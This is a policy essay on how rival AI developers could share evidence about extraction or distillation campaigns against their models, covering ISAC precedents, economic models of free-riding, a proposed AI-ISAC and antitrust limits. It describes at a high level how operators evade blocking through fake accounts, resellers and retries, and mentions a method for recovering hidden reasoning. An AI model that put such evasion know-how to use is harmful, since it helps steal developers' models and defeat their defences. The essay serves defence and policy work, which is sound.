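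Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small group. Readers can't easily guess who supplied an unsigned alert when a center has hundreds of members. The Forum has only six, and if it circulated a method for turning "thinking signatures" back into hidden reasoning, the other members would immediately suspect that the warning came from Anthropic. A small exchange also risks the kind of collapse that AIS suffered in 2022. Anthropic has disclosed far more about extraction than any other member, and the exchange might lose most of its material if Anthropic stopped contributing. But a few good contributors may be enough, since MS-ISAC kept most of its data after losing about 70 percent of its members.

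A bigger difference is that many of the indicators are customer accounts. A file correctly identified as malware stays malware, and deleting it harms nobody, whereas an account may belong to an honest business or the victim of a theft. Mistakes are also harder to notice. A company that blocks GitHub by accident will hear from its own engineers within minutes, but a provider that wrongly bans a small customer may lose the customer without learning of its mistake. Fraud reports shared between banks are a closer precedent than malware lists. FS-ISAC accepts reports of compromised cards and attempted account takeovers, in which the account often belongs to a victim, so its members already have to distinguish victims from fraudsters.

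An AI developer could use a rival's description of an extraction method to copy the rival's model, whereas a bank in an ISAC can't use a rival's phishing report to take the rival's customers. IT-ISAC's agreement would be poor protection against such copying. Members may use confidential information for any lawful purpose that its markings allow, and they must protect it for only two years. The agreement caps damages for a breach of confidentiality at twice the annual dues, or $50,000 for a top-tier member. Each member signs with the center, so a company whose secret leaks has no claim under the agreement against the member that leaked it. These terms are reasonable for lists of hostile network addresses, which soon lose their value, but the Forum's short list of permitted uses is a much better model for extraction methods.

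The harm from extraction is also more mixed. A hacked power company clearly endangers the public, while an extraction campaign may threaten public safety, the developer's sales or both. Rivals have an obvious reason to help protect the public, but much less reason to protect a competitor's sales.

Finally, the attacker may be a paying customer. ISACs assume that attackers are outsiders, so some let members share warnings quite widely. IT-ISAC members may pass confidential information to customers and business partners who sign a confidentiality agreement. A cloud company's customers could include the reseller through which the campaign runs. FS-ISAC's version of TLP:AMBER is safer because it limits recipients to a member's own staff and to service providers that help protect it. FS-ISAC also has a separate category for small American banks, which receive only critical notices and can't access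 the members' platforms. An AI exchange could place similar limits on resellers.

An attacker who pays for access leaves better evidence than a hacker. The victim of a break-in may have only a few traces of the attacker's software, while an AI provider has the attacker's sign-up details, means of payment and, unless a contract requires deletion, the full text of every request.

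## Why rivals may share less than they would gain from sharing

When a provider shares good evidence about an extraction campaign with competitors, most of the benefit goes to the recipients, who can block accounts they would have missed. The sender pays for the analysts' time, admits that a campaign got past its defences, and helps companies that are trying to win its customers. Legal fears also discourage sharing, and a later section covers them.

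*Shall we collaborate?* (2016) describes an economic model that divides the damage from a security breach into the victim's own loss, a loss the whole industry shares because its market shrinks, and sales lost to competitors. In an extraction campaign against Claude, Anthropic suffers the first loss. A cheap model trained on Claude's outputs may also take customers from OpenAI and Google, so they have a reason to help. But they could gain if Anthropic earned less and fell behind them in the next generation of models.

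### Why a firm might take and not give

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each firm minimises its spending plus its expected loss, which is the probability of a breach times the cost of a breach. When a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other firm, and the sharing firm loses nothing.

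In the simplest case, each dollar's worth of protection a firm gets from its rival replaces a dollar of its own spending. Suppose firms A and B would each spend $10 million on protection if neither shared, and that a firm that shares gives its rival protection worth half of what it spends.

| | A spends | B spends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Both share | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
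| Only B shares | $5 million | $10 million |

Both firms are equally well protected in all three rows. If both share, each saves a third of its budget. But A saves more by taking B's information and sending nothing, because B then does all its own work and A receives half of that larger effort. B can reason the same way, so neither shares and both spend $10 million. Gordon and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents told nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10 percent told an ISAC.

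*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for any number of firms that play the game once. Real rivals deal with one another for years, so they can stop sharing with a firm that withholds information, if they notice. Withholding is hard to notice with extraction, since a silent provider may have no information to share.

The 2003 model describes investigation costs well, because a developer that receives a rival's prompt pattern can skip much of the work of finding it and may be tempted to employ fewer investigators. Its assumption that sharing never hurts the sender is a poor fit, since a recipient could use a description of an extraction method to copy the sender's AI model. Gordon and colleagues also deliberately left out any profit a firm makes from its rival's breach, so their result probably understates the problem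 for close competitors.

### When the firms compete for customers

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models competition between two firms that sell similar products. Each firm first chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. A firm that shares information can lose customers if news of its breaches leaks. Sharing can also attract customers to the rival that receives the information, because customers trust a firm more when it learns from a competitor's security work.

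Firms in this model share more when their products are closer substitutes. When firm A shares information with firm B, B's product becomes more attractive, so B raises its price, and A can then raise its own. This easing of price competition is worth most where competition is strongest. Larger firms also share more, because they have more sales to gain from sharing.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share nothing unless sharing makes customers more willing to buy. Customers have good reason to care whether their bank learns about hackers from other banks. But distillation attempts don't expose customers' data, so customers have little reason to choose Gemini over GPT because Google hears about them. The student model, a third competitor that Gal-Or and Ghose leave out, could give developers another reason to share. If shared evidence weakens it, both developers may sell more. The gain depends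 on how much extraction helps the student, so this motive may be weak if Toner is right that extraction isn't the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms share less when the information lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then undercut them. The cost of screening for abuse grows with traffic, but it is probably a small part of the cost of running a model. In their analysis, firms left to themselves share less than would maximise their combined profits, and even the amount that would maximise those profits is less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour letting firms coordinate on security, but only if the firms don't use the meetings to fix prices.

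### Where blocked requests go

Neither model includes an attacker that moves to another provider. Suppose an attacker sends 10 million requests, half to provider A and half to provider B, and finds their AI models equally useful. A blocks 60 percent of the requests it receives, B blocks none, and the attacker resends 80 percent of blocked requests to the other provider. A answers 2 million requests and blocks 3 million, of which the attacker resends 2.4 million to B. B answers those and its original 5 million, so the attacker still gets 9.4 million answers.

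Now suppose A shares its indicators and B also blocks 60 percent. The providers answer 4 million requests at the first attempt and block 6 million. Of the blocked requests, 4.8 million are sent again to the other provider, which answers 40 percent of them, and so on. Each round is 48 percent as large as the one before (0.6 × 0.8), so the providers answer about 7.7 million requests in total, or 4 million ÷ (1 − 0.48).

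The table repeats the calculation for lower rates of retrying, in millions of requests.

| Blocked requests retried | Total answered, only A blocks | Total answered, both block | Answered by A, only A blocks | Answered by A, both block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 9.4 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 7.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

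Sharing removes 1.7 million answers when operators retry 80 percent of blocked requests, and about 3 million when they retry 20 percent or none. Sharing therefore helps most when moving is expensive or the other model is a poor substitute. The automatic switching that the US agencies described suggests the real retry rate is high, at least between companies that host the same model.

The last two columns show a reason to withhold that neither model covers. At the 80 percent rate, A answers almost twice as many hostile requests after it shares, because requests that B used to answer now come to A. B's total falls from 7.4 million to 3.8 million. A company that cares only about its own model would do better not to share, while one that cares about how much the student model learns in total would share.

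Choosing the right indicator to share can remove this conflict. The calculation assumes that every attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of failing. If the providers block a fixed instruction that appears in 60 percent of the requests, those requests fail at every provider, however often the operator retries them. The total drops to 4 million, and A answers no more than before. This lasts only until the operator rewrites the instruction, but it makes exact prompt patterns much better for a company to share than a general warning that alerts its rival.

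Providers also earn money from the requests they answer. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) includes this income in an economic model of distillation and gives an example in which a developer earns slightly more from a competitor that distills its model than from one that buys equally good data elsewhere at the same price. B might therefore be slow to block 2.4 million paying requests. Providers earn less, and may lose money, when operators use stolen credentials or run bulk subscriptions at full capacity.

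Blocking can also push operators towards buying transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that this is harder to stop than direct querying, so operators might replace some of the requests that disappear from the table with purchased transcripts.

### Rivals that refused

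The market for removing fake bank websites shows how much withholding information can cost. Banks hire "take-down" companies to remove these sites, and each company keeps its own list of them. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared the lists in work published in 2008 and summarised in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. When the company responsible for a bank didn't know about a site that another company had found, the site stayed up about five days longer. They estimated that two companies' failure to share put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Moran and Moore's *The Phish Market Protocol* reports that up to 40 percent of the sites imitating these companies' clients were known to others but not to the company responsible.

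Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, replied that finding these sites takes heavy investment. He argued that if the best companies had to give their lists to weaker competitors, they would leave the business and banks would be worse off. Moore and Clayton pointed out that anti-virus companies had shared samples of malicious software since the early 1990s and still competed. Moore failed to persuade the take-down companies to share, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

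Olson's objection is weaker for AI developers, which don't sell lists of distillers. But the banks could have insisted that the take-down companies they paid share their data. An AI developer's customers lose little when someone distills the model, so they have little reason to insist on sharing, and governments or the developers themselves have to push for it.

### Rules that reward sharing

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit association of security companies, deals with free riders by requiring members to contribute data before they can receive any. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it informally in 2014. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance*, large companies supply most of the data in many sharing schemes while smaller ones mostly consume it, which causes resentment.

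The Cyber Threat Alliance required each member to earn 10,000 points a day, according to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). A new indicator earned five points and each piece of context, such as the group thought to be responsible, earned ten, so a member could reach that total with 2,000 bare indicators or with 400 that each came with two pieces of context. Jenkins, in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, adds that the alliance labels each contribution with its sender's name, so members have to stand by what they send. Members were sharing more than 3.5 million indicators a month, though not everything they knew.

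AMTSO, an anti-malware testing body, asks members for at least 200 malicious samples a day in return for full access to its exchange. A daily quota would suit AI developers badly. Security companies see new malicious files every day, but a developer might go weeks without finding a new extraction campaign, and one with a less attractive model might rarely find any. Shutting that developer out would leave it unprepared when operators banned elsewhere moved to its model. Quotas also encourage padding, and a padded list of accounts could lead a rival to ban honest customers. AMTSO contacts contributors whose samples have little value.

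A better rule for AI developers would require effort instead of volume. Each member would search its records within a set time after receiving a warning and report the result, even if it found nothing. The alliance's history shows that finding nothing can be useful. During the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, most people assumed the malicious software was spreading by email. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* (2025), the members began to doubt this when they compared notes and found that none had seen such an email.

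Developers could also pay each other for information. Moore proposed a club for take-down companies in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* If A found 200 sites imitating B's clients that B had missed, and B found 100 that A had missed, B would pay A a finder's fee for the difference. The club would plant a few fake addresses in the shared list to catch members who claimed others' discoveries as their own. Moran and Moore later designed a cryptographic version that needs no central body and charges the buyer only for relevant sites it didn't already know. Judging by the 2026 disclosures, Anthropic would probably collect such fees and the other developers would pay them. But the fee would give sellers a reason to report doubtful accounts, and a distiller's account, unlike a fake bank website, is hard to verify by looking at it.

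### Intermediaries, anonymity and compulsion

Later economic models of sharing often include a neutral intermediary like an ISAC, according to the review *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024). The intermediary reduces embarrassment but adds another place from which secrets can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 a security company, NGSS, broke with the government-sponsored reporting center CERT, claiming that CERT had passed details of software flaws to third parties that might include competitors. An intermediary also depends on companies sending it information. Michael Daniel, the Cyber Threat Alliance's president, told Palo Alto Networks that sharing is usually someone's fifth or sixth priority, and that it works when an executive decides it matters.

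Anonymous submission protects the sender's reputation, but Packt, a technical publisher, warns in a guide to threat intelligence that security teams may not trust unattributed reports enough to use them. Anonymity also conflicts with rules that reward contributors, unless an intermediary tracks what each sender contributes.

Compulsory reporting would get around the incentive to withhold, but it creates other problems. In Gordon and colleagues' model, enforced sharing lowers every firm's total costs, partly because each firm spends less on its own security. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent, but the firm is still better off because it saves more than it loses. The public might not be better off if the breach lets a student model learn to attack software. A duty that applies only once a provider has detected a campaign also rewards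 providers that don't look very hard. It is also hard to ensure the quality of reports by law. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality* (2023) examines this problem among insurers that have to share data about cyber incidents.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Developers may also gain by overstating the threat. A company whose lead is shrinking would rather have investors blame copying than a competitor's good research. A company also has a stronger case for restrictions on Chinese rivals, or for permission to coordinate with American ones, if the campaigns look enormous.

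Sen and colleagues show how a developer's interests can diverge from its customers'. In their economic model, a large enough penalty always stops a competitor from distilling a developer's AI model if there is some chance of detecting it. But the penalty can also remove the competition, leaving the developer free to charge monopoly prices. Their analysis covers only prices and quality, so governments can't use it to judge whether the safety benefits would justify the penalty. It does give them reason to be careful when the companies that would profit from enforcement also supply the evidence for it.

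No outsider has shown that a developer exaggerated a campaign, and some of the disclosures look restrained. Anthropic attributed very little of its February total to DeepSeek, the name most likely to make headlines, and OpenAI admitted the gaps in its July case. But companies can exaggerate through their choice of figures. "24,000 fraudulent accounts" sounds alarming even if the answers they collected were worth little.

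Rivals can best spot an inflated claim, because they can search their own records for the same campaign. But they have little reason to challenge it publicly, since they would all benefit from the same laws. An exchange could publish the share of each member's warnings that other members independently confirmed. A low share wouldn't prove exaggeration, because some campaigns target only one company's model, but a member that reported many widespread campaigns nobody else could find would need to explain the discrepancy.

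## The proposed AI information sharing and analysis center

A neutral center could do things that rival developers find hard to do for one another, such as comparing their lists of suspects and noticing which members receive information without sharing any. The Trump administration proposed one for AI, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced that the center has opened, who would run it, or which companies could join.

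### What the plan proposes

The plan puts DHS, CISA's parent department, in charge of the AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The center's purpose, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is to promote sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Those sectors are the 16 groups of industries that the government considers essential, including energy, water and finance. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

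The plan also recommends that DHS advise companies on fixing flaws in AI systems and on countering hackers who use AI. It calls on federal agencies to prioritize telling companies about AI vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These recommendations concern hackers and software flaws more than customers who open accounts under false names.

### Whether extraction would count

Bloomberg's April 2026 report on the Forum's exchange suggested that the government meant the center partly for sharing information about distillation. The plan's wording only partly supports that reading. An "AI-security threat" could be an attack on an AI model, which would include extraction, or an attack carried out with one. But under the plan, the information would go to power companies, banks and hospitals, which can do little with a list of suspicious accounts at OpenAI.

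AI is not one of the 16 sectors. Developers could argue that they belong to the information technology sector, but the fit is loose, so some people want to change the list. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that asks the government to add AI, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centers. Adding AI would put developers plainly within the plan's wording and give them access to more federal services.

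A separate recommendation in the plan is more directly related to model extraction, though it doesn't mention the center. Under it, the defence and homeland security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies would help developers protect their AI innovations from hackers and insiders.

CISA's later description of the center focused more on developers. Nick Andersen, who then led the agency's cybersecurity work, told an industry conference on February 3, 2026 that the administration was committed to "supporting this industry", meaning AI. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government on phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. The method Moonshot used to recover Claude's hidden reasoning would qualify as a vulnerability in a model. It is less clear whether provider A's 600 accounts, which only sent paid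 requests under false names, would fit any of these categories. The plan therefore allows the center to cover extraction but doesn't require it to, and the officials who write its charter would have to decide.

### From a draft memo to other projects

Andersen also said the center depended on a "pre-decisional memo", a draft that officials had not yet approved and that was still circulating among agencies. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the memo contained several options and that Andersen knew of no launch date. There has been little public news since. In July, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop still had a story from that February day at the top of its AI-ISAC page.

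Meanwhile, the government started other projects that overlap with the proposed center. On July 15, the White House said it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about software flaws found by advanced AI, Insurance Journal reported in *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This carried out the president's June order for a clearinghouse. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

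On November 12 the task force considered standards for AI developers and ways to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. These topics are close to the plan's original purpose of protecting infrastructure from attackers who use AI. The task force could also take up extraction, but its reported discussions have not covered it.

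CISA is the obvious part of DHS to run an AI-ISAC, but it has weakened. More than a thousand people have left the agency, including many of its AI security experts, although Andersen insisted in June that it was ready to lead, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Michael Daniel, the Cyber Threat Alliance's president and a former White House cyber coordinator, said CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape policy on AI threats, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Geller (2026) noted in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that CISA's October plan mentions AI only briefly. A week later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the task force had left CISA out.

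Andersen, who spoke for the memo, had become CISA's acting director by July. But the White House has placed its dealings with AI companies outside the agency, and an AI-ISAC now seems unlikely without the task force's support.

### The councils that advise in private

In February, Andersen was also working on a replacement for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework that had let companies and agencies hold confidential talks since 2006. The two projects have different purposes, and an AI-ISAC could operate without the council.

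A federal agency that seeks collective advice from an outside group must normally follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires public notice of meetings, balanced membership and public records. Those rules don't suit meetings where, for example, power companies discuss flaws they haven't fixed. Congress let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) exempt some committees, and DHS exempted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Companies in each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors formed their own council, which could then meet officials privately and at short notice.

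DHS renewed CIPAC's charter for two years in September 2024, according to a notice reprinted by the eRulemaking Program. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, abolished CIPAC six months later. Companies could still work with CISA through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and with the NSA's collaboration center, but the sector councils had lost their legal means of advising the government as a group. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that infrastructure operators felt blindsided.

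The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), began on July 1, 2026. Its initial term is two years, which the secretary can extend, according to CISA's announcement in HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

| | CIPAC, 2006–2025 | ANCHOR-CI, since July 2026 | AI-ISAC, proposed |
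| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main job | Advising the government | Advising the government | Passing threat information among companies and agencies |
| Organised by | Sector | Sector, industry, region or shared problem | Technology |
| Who chooses members | Mostly the industries | CISA approves councils, members and leaders | Undecided |
| Place for AI developers | Only through an existing sector | Possibly a council on AI threats | Probably as members |

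In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray writes that cloud companies, data center operators and advanced technology firms often did not fit into the old sectors. The new councils could give them a place. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, another former CISA employee suggests a council on AI threats. Developers, cloud companies, the NSA and the FBI could use that council to discuss how extraction campaigns move between routes and to advise on what an AI-ISAC should do.

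A council like that would be a poor place to send provider A's warning, because councils meet to form recommendations and a warning about a prompt pattern has to reach engineers within hours. A center that only passes warnings between companies also doesn't need the exemption, because it doesn't give an agency collective advice. ISACs kept operating after CIPAC closed. DHS might need the exemption if it ran the AI-ISAC itself and asked members for joint recommendations, such as which resellers the government should punish.

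ANCHOR-CI retains CIPAC's exemption from the advisory committee law, but HIPAA Journal's broader statement that it retains CIPAC's legal protections needs qualifying. The advisory committee law concerns openness, so the exemption gives rival developers no permission under antitrust law. It also doesn't stop people from requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act, a limit that participants often misunderstand. Murray adds that the founding notice omits many of the detailed rules in CIPAC's charter, including those on records and membership lists, and presumably leaves them to later bylaws.

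### A new center or an existing one

IT-ISAC opposes creating a new center. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. Existing ISACs track all the threats their members face, which helps companies decide which to deal with first. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, other ISACs also track these threats, and the government already has trusted ways to send intelligence to all of these centers.

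This argument is convincing for attacks carried out with AI, because a bank needs much the same defences against a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. It applies much less to extraction, where the model is the target and the best evidence is in a few developers' customer records. A center for banks or hospitals has no members who hold those records.

The case against building a new institution still applies, because IT-ISAC or the Forum could take on the work. IT-ISAC's analysis-only label suits payment card data, but its rules on how members use shared information are too loose for details of extraction methods. The Forum has stricter rules but too few members and probably too little money for a team of analysts. Changing either group's rules or budget looks easier than getting rivals to trust a new institution.

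Andersen said the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that companies wouldn't later feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". The largest developers already had one, having signed the Forum's agreement four months before the plan came out. By April 2026, three of them were using the agreement against distillation, while the AI-ISAC was still a draft. Events so far therefore support Meserole's advice to strengthen existing channels first, though both Meserole and IT-ISAC speak for organisations that a new center might weaken.

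In the three-provider example, a new center would add little if A, B and C all belong to the Forum and A has a clear prompt pattern to share. It would add more if C were a non-member such as SpaceXAI, or if someone had to compare the three companies' records to find a pattern.

### Who would run it

Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that the plan called for DHS to create and run the center. By February, Andersen was talking about finding "the right balance" between government and industry leadership, which suggests that some options in the memo gave companies a larger role.

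Government control would make it easier to combine A's report with intelligence. If the NSA knew that a reseller managed some of the hostile accounts, cleared staff at the center could compare the NSA's list with A's and tell A which accounts to examine, without revealing how the NSA knew. A company-run center would have to wait for the agencies to declassify the information. A government-run center could also accept reports from every developer, including those outside the Forum.

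But A might report less, because CAISI would help set up the center and is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. An AI-ISAC could keep export officials out of its channels, as FS-ISAC does with financial regulators. Agencies would then receive the evidence only for detecting and disrupting campaigns, which might make it harder to use to justify sanctions.

A center that depends on the government can also disappear quickly. In March 2025 the government abolished CIPAC and cancelled much of MS-ISAC's funding. If an AI-ISAC lost its analysts partway through a campaign, A, B and C would have no agreed way to finish comparing their records. It looks safer for industry to run the center and fund it through company dues, with a few government liaisons to supply declassified leads. The Forum's six members could easily pay for it.

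### Who would belong

A center for developers alone could track an operator who moves from Claude to GPT, but would often lose one who reaches Claude through a cloud platform or an API aggregator. The September advisory calls for correlating records across these routes, which favours broad membership, though it didn't name the AI-ISAC as the place to do this. NSA, CISA and FBI also describe a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that get around developers' geographic restrictions.

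Cloud platforms should probably be full members, since they host the models that campaign operators are trying to reach and can ban accounts themselves. Whether to admit aggregators is a harder question, because each added member makes a leak more likely, and an aggregator that earns money from a campaign is far more likely to leak than the average member. If each member independently had a 2 percent chance of letting a particular warning leak to the operator, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 percent with six members and about 64 percent with 50.

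A lower class of membership could limit this risk. Aggregators in this class would answer specific questions and receive warnings only about accounts they carry. Transfer stations should get nothing, because they exist to hide the people the center is looking for.

Sharing information with infrastructure companies, as the plan proposes, has one use against extraction campaigns. An operator could steal a hospital's or manufacturer's API key and use it for part of a campaign, leaving the victim to pay without knowing it. The AI-ISAC could warn the victim through its sector's ISAC and tell it to replace the key, which would end the operator's access through that key without banning the victim.

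### American or allied

The plan refers only to US infrastructure sectors, but others want to include more parties. According to Axios, former CISA director Jen Easterly called in May for the agency to work with AI labs, cloud providers and international partners on dangerous software vulnerabilities. The September advisory encouraged sharing information about distillation with allied nations.

Foreign cloud companies and police would probably be more useful to an AI-ISAC than foreign developers, whose models attract fewer distillers. If the payment cards linking hostile accounts at two developers came from a bank in an allied country, police there could identify the cardholders much more easily than the FBI could. This wouldn't require full membership, since an AI-ISAC could keep liaisons with a few countries where resellers operate, as FS-ISAC does with Britain.

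## What antitrust law allows rivals to tell each other

Members of an AI-ISAC would be competitors, as the Forum's members already are, so antitrust law would apply to what they told one another. The central rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Justice Department (DOJ) can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for companies and up to ten years in prison for individuals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring civil cases, as can private plaintiffs, who collect three times their losses if they win.

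Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company acting alone can generally refuse any customer, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). In the three-provider example, provider A can therefore ban its hostile accounts without worrying about Section 1. It must consider the law when it tells B and C what it found, and it needs to be much more careful when the three discuss how to respond.

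### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", mainly fixing prices and dividing up customers or territories. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider the reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The defendants can then point to benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with less harm. These cases are slow and expensive, but defendants win most of them.

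Courts do not count every good reason for an agreement between rivals as a benefit under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would face the same problem if they argued that competition between them was dangerous. They would have a stronger defence if they argued that catching fraudulent customers helps the market work.

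Government approval isn't a defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials knew about the scheme and had gone along with it. The Court held that officials couldn't grant immunity without authority from Congress. The September advisory's call to share intelligence is good evidence that sharing has a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't give anyone immunity.

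### When an exchange of information breaks the law

An arrangement to swap information is an agreement, so Section 1 covers it even if the companies agree on nothing else. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes sold about 90 percent of the boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked a competitor what it had last charged a particular customer, the competitor usually answered, expecting the same in return. Although they had not agreed to charge any particular price, the Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange kept prices within a narrow range in a market with a few dominant sellers and nearly identical products.

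Exchanging information with competitors isn't illegal per se under antitrust law. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court wrote that exchanging prices and other information can sometimes make markets more competitive, and that the effect depends mostly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court decision, identified features of shared information that raise antitrust concerns. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down pay by sharing salary data, partly through an outside consultant. The court let the case go ahead. It was troubled that the data were current, specific enough to compare one company's jobs with another's, and unavailable to employees, and that the companies met to discuss them.

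The table applies these questions to evidence of an extraction campaign.

| Question | Less worrying | More worrying | Evidence of extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many companies compete? | Many | A few | A few developers make the strongest models |
| How old is the information? | Months or years | Current, or about the future | Current, because old indicators are nearly useless |
| How specific is it? | Averages for an industry | Particular companies or customers | Particular accounts |
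| Who sees it? | Buyers and sellers | Sellers only | Sellers only |
| What is it about? | Technical matters | Prices, output, business plans | Mostly technical matters |

Extraction evidence looks bad on every question except the last, which concerns its subject. That question matters most, and nobody can use a repeated prompt to fix a price. But a provider can't rely on the usual precautions of averaging the data or waiting until they are out of date, so it has to be strict about what its warnings cover.

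The best precedent for developers is probably *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers signed contracts to supply builders with cement for a particular job at a fixed price, and the builder could take less. Some builders signed contracts with several makers for the same job. If the market price rose, they took delivery from all of them and got far more cheap cement than the job needed. Each maker saw only its own contracts, so the makers' trade association collected the contracts and told members about the duplicates. The Supreme Court held that companies could lawfully gather and share information to prevent this kind of fraud.

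An extraction operator that opens accounts under false names at developers A, B and C is committing a fraud very similar to the one in the cement case. The Court in Container distinguished that case because the cement makers had been protecting themselves from fraud, which suggests that the exception survived. But Gypsum shows that it is narrow. The plasterboard makers in that case said they phoned one another to check whether customers were lying about a competitor's lower offer. The Court refused to exempt the calls because they concerned prices and the makers didn't need them to meet a competitor's offer in good faith. A developer should therefore expect to justify each detail it shares by showing that recipients need it to find the fraud.

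### Refusing a customer together

Companies that jointly refuse to deal with someone are running a group boycott. One of the leading cases is about copying. In the 1930s, American dress designers had little legal protection against manufacturers who sold cheaper copies of their designs. The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress and textile makers, organised its members to stop selling to any shop that stocked copies. It sent inspectors into shops, sent members cards showing which retailers were cooperating, and fined members who broke its rules. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. In 1936 the Guild's members made more than 60 percent of wholesale sales of dresses in the higher price range.

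The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The Guild argued that copying was wrong and that it was only protecting its members. The Court replied that even if every state had outlawed copying, the makers could not combine to enforce the ban themselves, in effect acting as a private government for the industry.

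This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers, who also complain of copying that existing law handles poorly. If A, B and C agreed to cut off any routing service that also offered DeepSeek's models, they would be doing almost exactly what the Guild did. An agreement to cut off a reseller that runs thousands of fake accounts would be much easier to defend, because extraction operators lie to get their accounts, whereas the shops the Guild boycotted were buying honestly and also stocked a competitor's goods.

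Later decisions are also more forgiving. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) involved a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that a joint refusal to deal is illegal per se only in certain circumstances, typically when dominant companies cut a competitor off from something it needs to compete and have no plausible efficiency reason. No one had shown that the cooperative had such power, so the rule of reason applied. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court described the per se rule as aimed at powerful firms that boycott suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor.

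A joint ban on Moonshot's accounts would meet some of those conditions. Moonshot competes with American developers, and the ban would deprive it of access it evidently values. The developers of the strongest models together have a lot of market power. Their defence would depend on the efficiency justification, and preventing fraud is a good one. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, but a cautious lawyer would want more certainty because the alternative is automatic liability and triple damages.

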